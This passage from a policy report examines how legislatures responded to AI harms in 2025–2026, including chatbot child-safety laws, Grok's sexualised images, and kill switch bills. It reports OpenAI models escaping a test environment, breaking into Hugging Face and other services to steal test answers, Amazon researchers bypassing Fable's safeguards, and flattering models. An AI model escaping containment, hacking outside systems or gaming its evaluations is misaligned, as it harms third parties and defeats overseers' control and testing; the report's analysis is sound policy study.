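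Civil liberties groups objected that a platform with 48 hours to decide will tend to remove anything someone complains about, including lawful images. The risk is real because the act penalises platforms for leaving an image up but not for wrongly taking one down.

### Grok

The next scandal involved Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok can reply to posts on X, the social network that Musk also owns. Around the end of December 2025, users began replying to women's photographs with requests that Grok undress them or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results in public. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. In January, xAI restricted image generation on X to paying users, then said it had stopped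 Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes.

The Take It Down Act was poorly suited to this. Its removal requirement had not yet taken effect, and it punishes people who publish such images but does not prohibit companies from offering software that makes them. California's attorney general opened an investigation under state law instead.

British and European regulators could act under existing laws, without waiting for a legislature. On 12 January Ofcom, which enforces Britain's Online Safety Act, opened a formal investigation of X. On 26 January the European Commission opened proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act. Britain's Parliament had also made it a crime in 2025 to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, but ministers had not brought that section into force. They now hurried to bring it into force, and promised to ban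 apps designed to undress people in images.

### The DEFIANCE Act

The US Senate responded on 13 January by passing the DEFIANCE Act without opposition. The bill would let people sue anyone who, without their consent, knowingly makes or shares a sexual deepfake of them, or asks for one and receives it. Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* gives the damages as $150,000, or $250,000 if the image is connected to assault, stalking or harassment. Victims would have ten years to sue. A company like xAI could still argue that the user, not the company, made the image.

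Like SB 243, the bill predated the scandal that helped it. The Senate had passed a version in July 2024, but it died in the House.

The House had not voted on the DEFIANCE Act by early December 2026, ten months after Grok was front-page news. On 17 November Paris Hilton, who says more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her exist online, returned to the Capitol to ask for a vote (CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote*). If the House does not pass the bill before this Congress ends in January, its supporters will have to start again.

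### Why some of these laws passed quickly

Unlike most of the public, the parents had a large personal stake, and legislators found them hard to refuse. When Newsom celebrated the new laws in September 2026, Maria Raine sat between two legislators and held a photograph of her son, as pictured in the Associated Press' *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026). Common Sense Media supplied the staff and lawyers that a few bereaved families could not.

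The remedies were also easy to explain, and neither party had a settled position against them. Republicans and Democrats could both support removing fake nude pictures of girls without agreeing on how to regulate AI in general.

Low cost to the largest firms probably mattered at least as much. The Take It Down Act and Adam's Law both had support from companies they regulate, while AB 1064, which might have made those companies lose their teenage users, did not become law. Character.AI gave up its under-18 users on its own, so it bore most of the cost of a rule about minors before the rule existed.

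None of these explanations fits the DEFIANCE Act well. It has a famous advocate, a narrow remedy and little visible industry opposition, but it still has not passed. Fight for the Future's *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* says the only obstacle is getting Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule a vote. This is a campaign group's view, but it fits the record. A bill without powerful opponents may still stall if nobody powerful is pushing for it, as the First Lady did for the Take It Down Act.

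### What the deaths can prove

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. It told the court that he had been suicidal long before he used ChatGPT, which had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Even when a transcript shows that a safeguard failed, it can't establish what would have happened without the chatbot. About half of American teenagers say they use companion chatbots, according to a report that the Assembly committee cites, so some teenagers who die by suicide will have been users even if chatbots do no harm. Cases in which a chatbot talks someone out of suicide won't lead to lawsuits and probably won't make the news.

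There is some experimental evidence about how chatbots could do harm, though the harms measured are much less serious than suicide. In a study published in Science in 2026, Stanford researchers found that AI models endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49 per cent more often than people did. A single conversation with a flattering model made participants more certain they were right and less willing to repair a quarrel. They also trusted the model more, which gives companies a reason to keep their models flattering.

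The committee's staff had a good answer to much of this. The bill mostly restricts statements that would probably get an adult into legal trouble if made to a child, and legislators can forbid those without proof that they caused a particular death. The argument is weaker for limits on how long a teenager may chat. TechNet made a fair complaint that nobody yet knew whether SB 243 was working, because companies don't have to start reporting on it until July 2027.

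Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, warns of a moral panic. Ambrose counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills and thinks many copy age checks and bans that did not work for social media. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that a federal proposal, the CHATBOT Act, would impose one model of parenting on every family (Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*). These objections support careful drafting more than inaction, but legislatures responding to a child's death do not always draft carefully.

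### Do narrow laws use up attention?

None of these laws would do much about an AI system that could help someone attack a power grid or make a weapon. They also don't cover all the harms that chatbots have allegedly caused. Most of the protections in Adam's Law apply only to people under 18, but the committee's list of alleged cases includes a 23-year-old who died in Texas and a 20-year-old suspected of a mass shooting in Florida.

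There is little sign in California that legislators will pass a law about children and consider AI dealt with, as some people who worry about larger dangers fear. In autumn 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a safety law for developers of frontier models, two weeks before SB 243, and the California Governor's Office (2025) listed the two together. In August 2026, after security incidents involving its own models, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The campaigns also share members. Encode, a youth-led group that had sponsored SB 53, also supported Adam's Law and wanted it to be stronger.

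The worry is more plausible in Congress, where time for votes is scarcer. In early 2026, the law firm report *AI Trends for 2026* (MoFo Tech) said that Congress was turning to narrow bills because it could not agree on a comprehensive one. If so, the narrow bills did not displace a broad one. By September, Senate negotiators were drafting a broad bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The bill would also override state AI laws, so it might undo some of the narrow state laws unless Congress makes an exception for children.

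## The frontier AI incidents of 2026 and the political response

Child safety laws passed partly because legislators could see who had been hurt, but the 2026 incidents involving frontier models had no such victims. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into another company's computers, and two days later members of Congress introduced a bill in response. By early December Congress had passed no law on frontier models. The federal government had relied instead on an executive order, temporary export controls and promises that six companies signed at the White House. Some of these measures came before the breach.

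### Mythos and the June measures

The Trump administration took office in 2025 wanting fewer AI rules, and it cancelled a 2023 order that had made frontier developers share safety test results with the government. David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, thought the leading companies wanted rules so complicated that only they could follow them. He accused the AI developer Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through "fearmongering". *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) traces the change in the administration's attitude to April 2026, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model. The model's ability to find weaknesses in software alarmed national security officials, and financial regulators feared that models like it would lead to a wave of attacks on banks.

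The alarm over Mythos was about damage that such models might do later, so it was not a focusing event as Birkland defines one. It probably moved the government because those alarmed included the heads of the National Security Agency and the CIA, who both voiced grave concerns about the latest models' hacking abilities. Their agencies have money, experts and access to the president, so they don't have the trouble organising that a diffuse public does.

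In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, written before the July breach, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the slowness of political institutions to that of a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* that takes a whole day to say hello. In early June President Trump ordered federal agencies to strengthen their networks against AI-powered attacks and to set up a classified process for evaluating frontier models' capabilities. The order invited developers to give the government access to new models 30 days before release, but stated that nothing in it authorised a "mandatory government licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

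Later that week the Commerce Department put export controls on Mythos and on Fable, the version of it that Anthropic sold to the public with extra safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around those safeguards. The controls barred only foreign nationals from using the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including its own staff. The department lifted the controls about two weeks later, after Anthropic had strengthened Fable's safeguards and agreed to help develop a common scale for rating how serious such workarounds are. According to OpenAI, the government asked it around the same time to hold back its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released the model widely on 9 July after talks about its safeguards.

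Within weeks of promising not to license models, the government had in effect taken one company's models off the market and delayed another's. It denied that it was running a licensing system. Officials could act quickly because they used powers they already had, as Interior Secretary Hickel did after the Santa Barbara blowout.

By mid-July the White House was also reviewing a proposal for an industry body to set standards for frontier models. The body would be based on the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had suggested a similar body, with voluntary membership at first. All of this began before anyone outside OpenAI knew what its models had done, so the breach cannot have caused it.

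### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models and data, announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems. Five days later OpenAI said that its models were responsible. OpenAI (2026) explains that the company had turned off some of the safeguards that normally make its models refuse to hack, so that it could measure how well they could do it. The models were supposed to be confined to a test environment, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

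The models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. They also used accounts on four other online services. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI's security team noticed the activity separately. OpenAI then deactivated the unreleased model and invited two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess what the models had done.

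Other developers soon reported similar incidents. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests, after a mistake left the models connected to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered other companies' systems during tests. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes a "flood" of AI security incidents. A series of tanker accidents had similarly kept oil spills in the news while Congress worked on the Oil Pollution Act.

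The breach fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event well in that it was sudden, apparently the first of its kind at the time, and known to the public within days. But no one was injured, and there were no photographs. Some security experts had predicted that governments would act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI". That meltdown had few concrete results, and the breach may be similar in this respect.

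Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, said that leading American models had refused to help his staff analyse it, because studying an attack looks a lot like preparing one. His company instead used a Chinese model that it could run on its own servers. Delangue concluded that defenders need open models without restrictions. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University likewise wanted the American government to support American open models. Robert Trager of Oxford thought governments were more likely to restrict open models, and argued that they would then owe companies more help in defending themselves. People had disagreed much less about how to respond to sexual deepfakes.

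On 29 September the New York Times reported, based on company emails, that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the security of its models months before the breach, and that executives had called for faster testing. The emails shifted attention from what had gone wrong to what the company had known, as the tobacco papers had done.

### The kill switch bills

On 23 July Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers to keep the technical ability to shut down, suspend or slow their most advanced models, and to report serious incidents to the government. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in an emergency. Some of the drafting probably preceded OpenAI's disclosure two days earlier, because such a bill would be hard to write from scratch in that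 time.

*OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, gives the bill's main thresholds. The bill would apply to companies earning at least $500 million a year from AI, and generally to models that took at least $100 million of computing to develop. Events that could justify a shutdown order include at least 10 deaths, at least $100 million in economic damage, an attempt by a model to hide its abilities or evade shutdown, and other losses of control. The July breach killed nobody, and there is no sign that it caused close to $100 million in damage, so it would have had to qualify as a loss of control. Even if it had qualified, Hugging Face had stopped the attack before the government could have ordered a shutdown, so the duty to report would have been more useful.

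Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports penalties of up to $2 million a day for lacking a kill switch and $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order. For a company that only just met the revenue threshold, 25 days of the larger fine would equal a year's AI revenue. The thresholds would also exempt most startups, so Sacks's complaint largely doesn't apply to this bill.

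Other legislators wanted rules that would apply before an emergency. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, called for regular independent safety tests, mandatory disclosure of security incidents and international cooperation.

In September the Senate had at least three AI bills before it, none with a timetable for a vote. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, had a kill switch bill, Bernie Sanders had a bill to ban superintelligence, and Josh Hawley had a safety bill. Kennedy's bill was milder than the House version because the companies, not the government, would decide when to use the switch.

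On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance his bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it. According to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul feared that a broad requirement would reach search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would need a kill switch for software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence. Kennedy refused, saying another study would only cause delay.

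One objection is weak evidence of how many senators opposed the bill, but Kennedy's reason for trying the shortcut is more informative. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, that passing an AI bill by the usual route "would be impossible" before the November midterm elections, and probably for the rest of the year.

The more ambitious effort was a negotiation between Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. By late September their talks had stalled. Cruz said he was "frustrated" that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

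Congress had even less time to act than it had after Deepwater Horizon. OpenAI's disclosure came 166 days before the end of the sitting Congress, while the oil rig exploded 258 days before the end of an earlier one. Kefauver's drug bill, which senators already knew well, became law 87 days after thalidomide reached the front page. In mid-October, 87 days after OpenAI's disclosure, Cruz and Klobuchar still had not agreed on a text.

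Preparing a proposal in advance may also be less useful in AI than in other fields, because a draft about frontier models may be out of date before a policy window opens. A House task force had published a report on AI with principles for legislation, but Speaker Mike Johnson said that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" what it proposed. A speaker who doesn't want to hold a vote would also have reason to make this argument.

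### Developers ask for a slower pace

On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and usually an advocate of fast progress, said the breach had forced his company to pause its model training. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development".

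Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks could catch up. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, so the breaches were not his only motive. An Anthropic employee had resigned over safety a few days earlier, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). The Irish Times' *OpenAI boss and Elon Musk back calls to put brakes on ‘reckless’* (2026) reports that Altman and Musk supported the appeal.

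Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, did not support Amodei's appeal for slower development. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) reports that he told a conference in San Francisco on 15 September to "run as fast as you can", on the same day that Amodei repeated his appeal there. Nvidia sells the chips that developers use to train and run their models, so it stands to lose sales if they slow down. The industry was therefore divided, as the British banks had been after the financial crisis.

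When companies warn that their own products are dangerous, many people suspect them of advertising. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, security expert Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI's disclosure "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Jake Williams, another security researcher, thought OpenAI's description of its test environment as "highly isolated" was either an excuse or marketing, and suspected an ordinary failure of control.

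The incident was most likely real, and OpenAI most likely tried to present it as flatteringly as it could. We don't have to rely on OpenAI's word that the intrusion happened, because Hugging Face found it and reported it first. The breach also harmed OpenAI, which had to pause training, slow its research and defend itself against a lawsuit. But the critics have some evidence. In its announcement, OpenAI dwelt on how capable its models were and invited security teams to apply for access to them.

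Self-interest is harder to rule out in the call for a slowdown. A limit on everyone's progress would hurt the leading companies, including Anthropic, less than those trying to catch up. Amodei acknowledged that people had accused his company of hype and regulatory capture. He might benefit from a slowdown and still be right that one is needed, just as the CFC makers profited from restrictions that protected the ozone layer.

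The suspicion has political effects whether or not it is justified, because it gives legislators a reason to ignore the people who know most about the models. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained in the week after the disclosure that few people seemed ready to accept what the breach implied. (Its columnist also disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic.)

### The White House accord

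At the end of September, Trump met the heads of the largest AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". They promised to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to give staff enough authority to stop the models from breaking into other systems. They also promised outside audits and reviews by an independent committee of each company's board.

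Trump called the agreement "morally binding" but announced no way to enforce it. He praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and continued to oppose federal legislation. Mark Zuckerberg called the agreement a start. Earlier that month, the heads of three of the six companies had publicly supported slowing down, but the agreement did not require it, which probably made it easier for Nvidia to sign.

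The accord had no deadlines until 3 December. The companies then agreed on some with the government's AI task force, which it calls the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out the dates:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
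- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to "aim" to have its independent board committee meet to review compliance.

The auditors have no deadline. Each company also hires its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Microsoft and Amazon are not signatories.

The promises may still have more force than an ordinary pledge, because in June the government showed that it needed no new law to stop a company from offering a model. A developer that broke its promise would have to consider that the government might do so again. But this threat depends entirely on what the administration wants, and a later president could drop the accord more easily than Interior Secretary Burgum reversed the break-up of the offshore oil regulator.

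### The bills of December

By 4 December legislators had written three much stronger proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The table follows the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
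| Sponsors | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Lori Trahan (Democrat) |
| Who evaluates models | Government staff inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Main requirement | Models must meet government safety standards before the company uses or releases them | The government must approve a model before release | No binding federal safety standards |

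The SAFE AI Act would also hold developers liable when their models do unintended harm to others. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, limit how fast a company's models improve and require a set level of human oversight. In practice, the center could use these powers to forbid fully automated AI research. This is the only one of the three that directly addresses the slowdown Amodei asked for. Amodei had proposed his own principles for legislation in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

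Some of the proposals address the July breach better than others. OpenAI never intended to release the more capable of the two models, so a rule requiring approval before release would not have covered it. In July, Peter Wallich, a former official at Britain's AI Security Institute, called existing AI laws "fundamentally limited" for this reason, since most do not cover what companies do with models internally. The SAFE AI Act does cover internal use. But the breach happened during a safety evaluation, so a law that only required more evaluations could have created more chances for the same accident. The most relevant rules are those on how securely a company must confine a model while testing it.

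None of the three bills would preempt stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". The draft that Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating in September would have overridden state AI laws. It may still be too early to call this a defeat for the industry, because two of the three bills have only Democratic sponsors, who might accept preemption to win Republican votes.

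All of them may run out of time, because that Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and the SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft in December. Most of the Act's provisions would take effect only 18 months after it passed, but the Commerce Secretary would get the power to issue emergency halting orders almost immediately.

### What has become law

The main American laws on frontier models were signed before the incidents. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents to the state. It caps fines at $1 million per violation, while the House's kill switch bill would impose fines of $20 million for each day of noncompliance. New York's governor signed a similar law to SB 53, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance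 across the United States and abroad.

California's two laws on AI auditors came after the breach. They could matter for the White House accord, which requires audits but leaves much about them unspecified. OpenAI's request in August that California strengthen SB 53 is also easier to attribute to the incidents than anything Congress did, because the company cited them as its reason.

A nonprofit legal group and a law firm filed a class action against OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the breach violated California's law against computer fraud. They argue that OpenAI is liable even if its models acted on their own. Hutchins had noted that hacking laws usually require someone to break in knowingly, and OpenAI did not intend to attack Hugging Face. A ruling on that point might change developers' behaviour sooner than a statute would, as lawsuits did with tobacco companies.

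### Super PACs and the midterms

AI companies and their investors were funding super PACs for the midterms well before the breach. These political groups may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, including money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It supports candidates who favour light national rules over differing state ones. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival network, Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

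Anthropic's gift is unusual in Olson's terms, because a diffuse public rarely has a rich firm paying for its side of the argument. But it leaves the candidates it supports partly dependent on one developer's money, and makes it easier for opponents to repeat Sacks's charge of regulatory capture. The first commitments to Leading the Future were at least five times as large as Anthropic's gift.

Democrats won control of Congress in November. The result is weak evidence of how voters felt about AI, since the president's party usually loses seats in midterms and voters had many other things to be angry about. A super PAC network's win rate would also be weak evidence, because super PACs often back candidates who are likely to win anyway. Their advertisements often concern whatever subject will move the most votes, which may not be the one their donors care about. An industry that does best when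 the public pays little attention to its issues has good reason to run advertisements about other subjects.

The result does change who can schedule a vote. From January, Cruz will no longer control the Senate Commerce Committee and Johnson will no longer control the House floor, though any bill will still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. In the newsletter Transformer, Hashim and colleagues say they expect AI spending in the 2028 campaign to far exceed the midterm total.

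### Did the incidents change public opinion?

Many Americans were worried about AI before the incidents of 2026. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share who felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in 2023, and was 50 per cent in 2025. The largest shift came soon after ChatGPT appeared, about three years before the Hugging Face breach. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development.

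Polls after July found similar worries. In a September poll linked in The Express Tribune's report on Kennedy's bill, a majority of Americans saw a risk that AI could destroy humanity. Transformer's own poll, published in early December, found that voters wanted the next president to support an AI slowdown. Their questions differ from Pew's and Gallup's, so we can't measure the breach's effect on opinion by comparing the results.

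The breaches most likely worked by drawing public attention, as in Culpepper and colleagues' Cambridge Analytica experiment. If so, they activated latent opinion that had existed since at least 2023. However, some of the clearest changes of position came from people who already followed AI closely, such as Altman.

Other grievances could explain the politicians' new interest. Many communities object to data centres because they use so much electricity and water, and many workers fear that AI will take their jobs. Both concerns are more tangible than an intrusion into Hugging Face's servers, but they do not explain the content of the December bills very well. Legislators responding to these concerns would restrict data centre construction, make data centres pay more for power, or help workers who lose their jobs. The bills deal with testing, control over models and the power to stop a release,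 which are much closer to what went wrong in July.

The grievances may have reinforced each other. Voters angry about their electricity bills give a legislator less reason to fear opposing an AI company on any subject, including model safety. Nvidia also faced a scandal over chips that had allegedly reached China through another company. In the week the new bills appeared, members of both parties berated Huang about the chips at hearings. He said he had not known of any diversion. The scandal left Nvidia in a poor position to lobby against a slowdown, which Huang had opposed more openly than any other chief executive.

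Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University said in July that the breach might not lead to regulation by itself, but that it came only months after Mythos had alarmed American regulators. The order of events supports him, since Mythos came before the June order and the export controls, and the breach came before the kill switch bills and the accord. Without Mythos, officials might well have treated the breach as one company's security failure.

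## What size and kind of AI incident would shift the political balance

The Hugging Face breach, which killed nobody, led legislators to write several bills, but Congress had passed none of them by early December 2026. Past disasters and scandals give little support to the idea that Congress will act once an AI incident is bad enough. Legislatures have responded strongly to some events that killed no one and weakly to some that killed many. Their response seems to depend more on whether somebody had a proposal ready, whether people agreed on whom to blame, and whether those who controlled the timetable wanted a vote.

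### Twelve cases compared

The table counts the time to a law from when the event became widely known. The entries on industry unity are rough judgements, since firms rarely announce that they disagree with each other.

| Event | Harm | Visible victims? | Clearly responsible firm? | Proposal ready? | Industry united? | Time to law | What the industry kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide, 1962 | Over 10,000 children injured worldwide, about 17 in the US | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | 3 months | Patents and prices |
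| Santa Barbara, 1969 | No deaths, up to 100,000 barrels of oil | Birds and beaches | Yes | Partly | Mostly | 11 months | Federal leases |
| Exxon Valdez, 1989 | No deaths, almost 11 million gallons of oil | Wildlife and coast | Yes | Yes | At first | 17 months | Cap on offshore drillers' damages |
| Tobacco papers, 1994 | Disease among smokers over decades | Some | Yes | No | Until Philip Morris backed a law | 15 years | Right to sell cigarettes |
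| Goldman Sachs, 2010 | Investors' losses | No | Yes | Yes | Unclear | 3 months | Exemptions for small banks |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | 11 deaths, about 206 million gallons of oil | Yes | Yes | Partly | Unclear | No comparable law | The same cap on damages |
| Snowden, 2013 (EU) | Loss of privacy | Few | No, a spy agency | Yes | Mostly | 5 years to take effect | Milder rules than campaigners wanted |
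| Cambridge Analytica, 2018 (California) | Data on up to 87 million people | No | Yes | Yes | Mostly | 3 months | A chance to weaken the law later |
| Facebook files, 2021 (US) | Disputed harm to teenagers | Some | Yes | No | Mostly | No federal law in 5 years | Personalised feeds |
| Chatbot deaths, 2025 (California) | Several teenagers' deaths | Yes | Yes, though the firms dispute it | Yes | At first | 7 weeks, and a stricter law after a year | Teenage users |
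| Grok, 2026 (US) | About 3 million sexualised images | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little open opposition | No new federal law in 11 months | No federal ban on the software |
| Hugging Face, 2026 (US) | No deaths or injuries | No | Yes | Partly | No | No federal law in 4 months | Promises in place of rules |

A law followed six of the twelve events in less than a year and a half, and in all six cases at least an early version of the proposal existed before the event. The two events with no existing proposal, the tobacco papers and the Facebook files, led to no quick federal law. A ready proposal therefore looks close to necessary for a fast response, but it isn't enough. The Senate had already passed a bill once before the Grok scandal, and there is still no law.

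Visible victims seem to matter less than campaigners think. The public could not easily picture Goldman's investors or the Facebook users whose data leaked, yet a law followed each scandal within three months. The importance of a clearly responsible firm is harder to judge, because eleven of the twelve events had one. A fair test would need events without an agreed culprit, and those rarely become famous.

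The table also leaves out who controlled the timetable, which helped California's privacy law but hurt the 2010 oil bills and the DEFIANCE Act.

In most of these cases the industry kept what earned it the most money. Drug firms kept their patents, oil companies their leases, and Meta its personalised feeds. If AI follows the same pattern, developers will accept incident reports, audits and perhaps a kill switch, and will fight hardest for the freedom to train and release more capable models. But twelve famous cases are too few to separate causes that so often occurred together, and the pattern may partly reflect which cases people remember.

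### Three nuclear accidents

Nuclear power is a cleaner test of whether harm predicts the response, because three accidents happened in the same industry. The death tolls and most of the national responses below come from *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a list by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for lessons about AI.

| | Deaths | National responses | International response |
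|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | None at the time, and later harm too small to measure | Stricter American regulation, and no new plants begun for decades | Voluntary safety reviews |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | About 30 within three months, and by a disputed estimate 9,000 later from cancer | Italy closed all its plants after a referendum | Two binding conventions within five months |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Perhaps 130 later from cancer | Japan shut all its reactors and later reopened some, and Germany decided to close its own | A non-binding action plan |

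Three Mile Island did the least harm, but it had large effects in the United States. About 140,000 people left the area, and *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened twelve days earlier. As Birkland argues, the accident did less than the Exxon Valdez spill to produce a law, but the regulator reformed operator training and emergency planning, and the industry set up its own institute to inspect plants. AI Impacts notes that power companies had cancelled many planned plants before the accident, so people probably overstate its role in the long halt in construction.

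Chernobyl and Fukushima both received the highest rating on the international scale for nuclear accidents, but only Chernobyl led to new treaties. Its fallout had crossed several borders, and workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected it, before the Soviet government admitted that anything had happened. This showed that countries had no obligation to warn their neighbours. The International Atomic Energy Agency, of which the Soviet Union was a member, already employed nuclear experts and lawyers who could draft a treaty.

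The two conventions covered warning other countries and helping them after an accident. They did not regulate how reactors were built or run, so governments had to change little by signing. By 2011 the duty to warn already existed, which may be why Fukushima seemed to need no new treaty. Germany's decision is harder to explain by the harm done, since the accident happened on the other side of the world. But Germans had demonstrated against nuclear power after Three Mile Island, and the anti-nuclear movement had been campaigning for decades.

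An event may shift the political balance without identifiable victims. Scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed two years later to phase out the chemicals responsible. A United Nations programme had prepared the framework for a treaty, and DuPont, a leading manufacturer, had developed substitutes it could sell at a profit. AI has no international body with comparable experts and authority, so a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl might take much longer to lead to a treaty.

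### When an event helps the organised side

Mass shootings in the United States provide better statistical evidence, because there have been many of them and nobody can predict which state will have the next one. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019), in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, collected 20,409 gun bills proposed and 3,199 gun laws enacted in the fifty states between 1990 and 2014. They counted a shooting if it killed at least four people, including at least three with no family or romantic tie to the killer, and was unrelated to gangs or other crime. They then compared changes in lawmaking in states with a recent shooting to changes in other states.

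A mass shooting led to about 15 per cent more gun bills the following year in the state where it happened, or 2.4 extra bills in an average state. Each additional death added about 2.3 per cent. Mass shootings caused only about 0.13 per cent of gun deaths, but Luca and colleagues estimate that one death in a mass shooting prompts as many bills as roughly 125 deaths in ordinary gun murders. That estimate is imprecise, though it fits Birkland's idea that sudden, rare events get far more attention than steady harm.

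In states with Republican legislatures, the number of enacted laws that loosened gun restrictions rose by 115 per cent in the year after a shooting. Shootings had no significant effect on laws that tightened restrictions, or on the laws that Democratic legislatures passed. Laws that tightened restrictions did become more common after shootings that killed ten or more people, but that result depends on only eleven cases.

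One explanation is that gun owners were better organised. Gun control groups had less than a tenth of the membership of the National Rifle Association, and supporters of gun rights were more likely to write letters or give money. Another is that Republican legislators wanted looser laws anyway and used the attention to pass them. The effect was no stronger in states where more people owned guns, which counts somewhat against voters driving it. Both sides are large groups, so this isn't a case of a concentrated industry beating a diffuse public, but it does show that public attention doesn't automatically favour restrictions.

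The result has some weaknesses. The two people who classified the laws disagreed about 48 per cent of them, so the findings on loosening and tightening use only 37 per cent of the laws. The method also can't detect the effect of a shooting that changed policy across the whole country. The balance may have changed since 2014, too. Poliquin told UCLA Anderson Review that gun control supporters had become better organised, and that he expected them to have specific policies ready whenever the issue made news.

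An AI incident would likewise create an opening for whoever was organised and in office at the time. Legislators friendly to developers could respond to a cyberattack by buying AI systems for defence, or by overriding state laws in the name of a single national standard.

### How large a warning shot would have to be

People who expect a warning shot to change AI policy disagree about its size, partly because they define the term differently. This report has so far used it to mean an event that falls short of a global catastrophe. AI Impacts also quotes a definition that requires a global catastrophe, one that reduces the risk of something worse by making people more worried. A related term, "fire alarm", means an event that makes everyone aware that it is time to act and makes acting socially acceptable, whether or not the event harms anybody.

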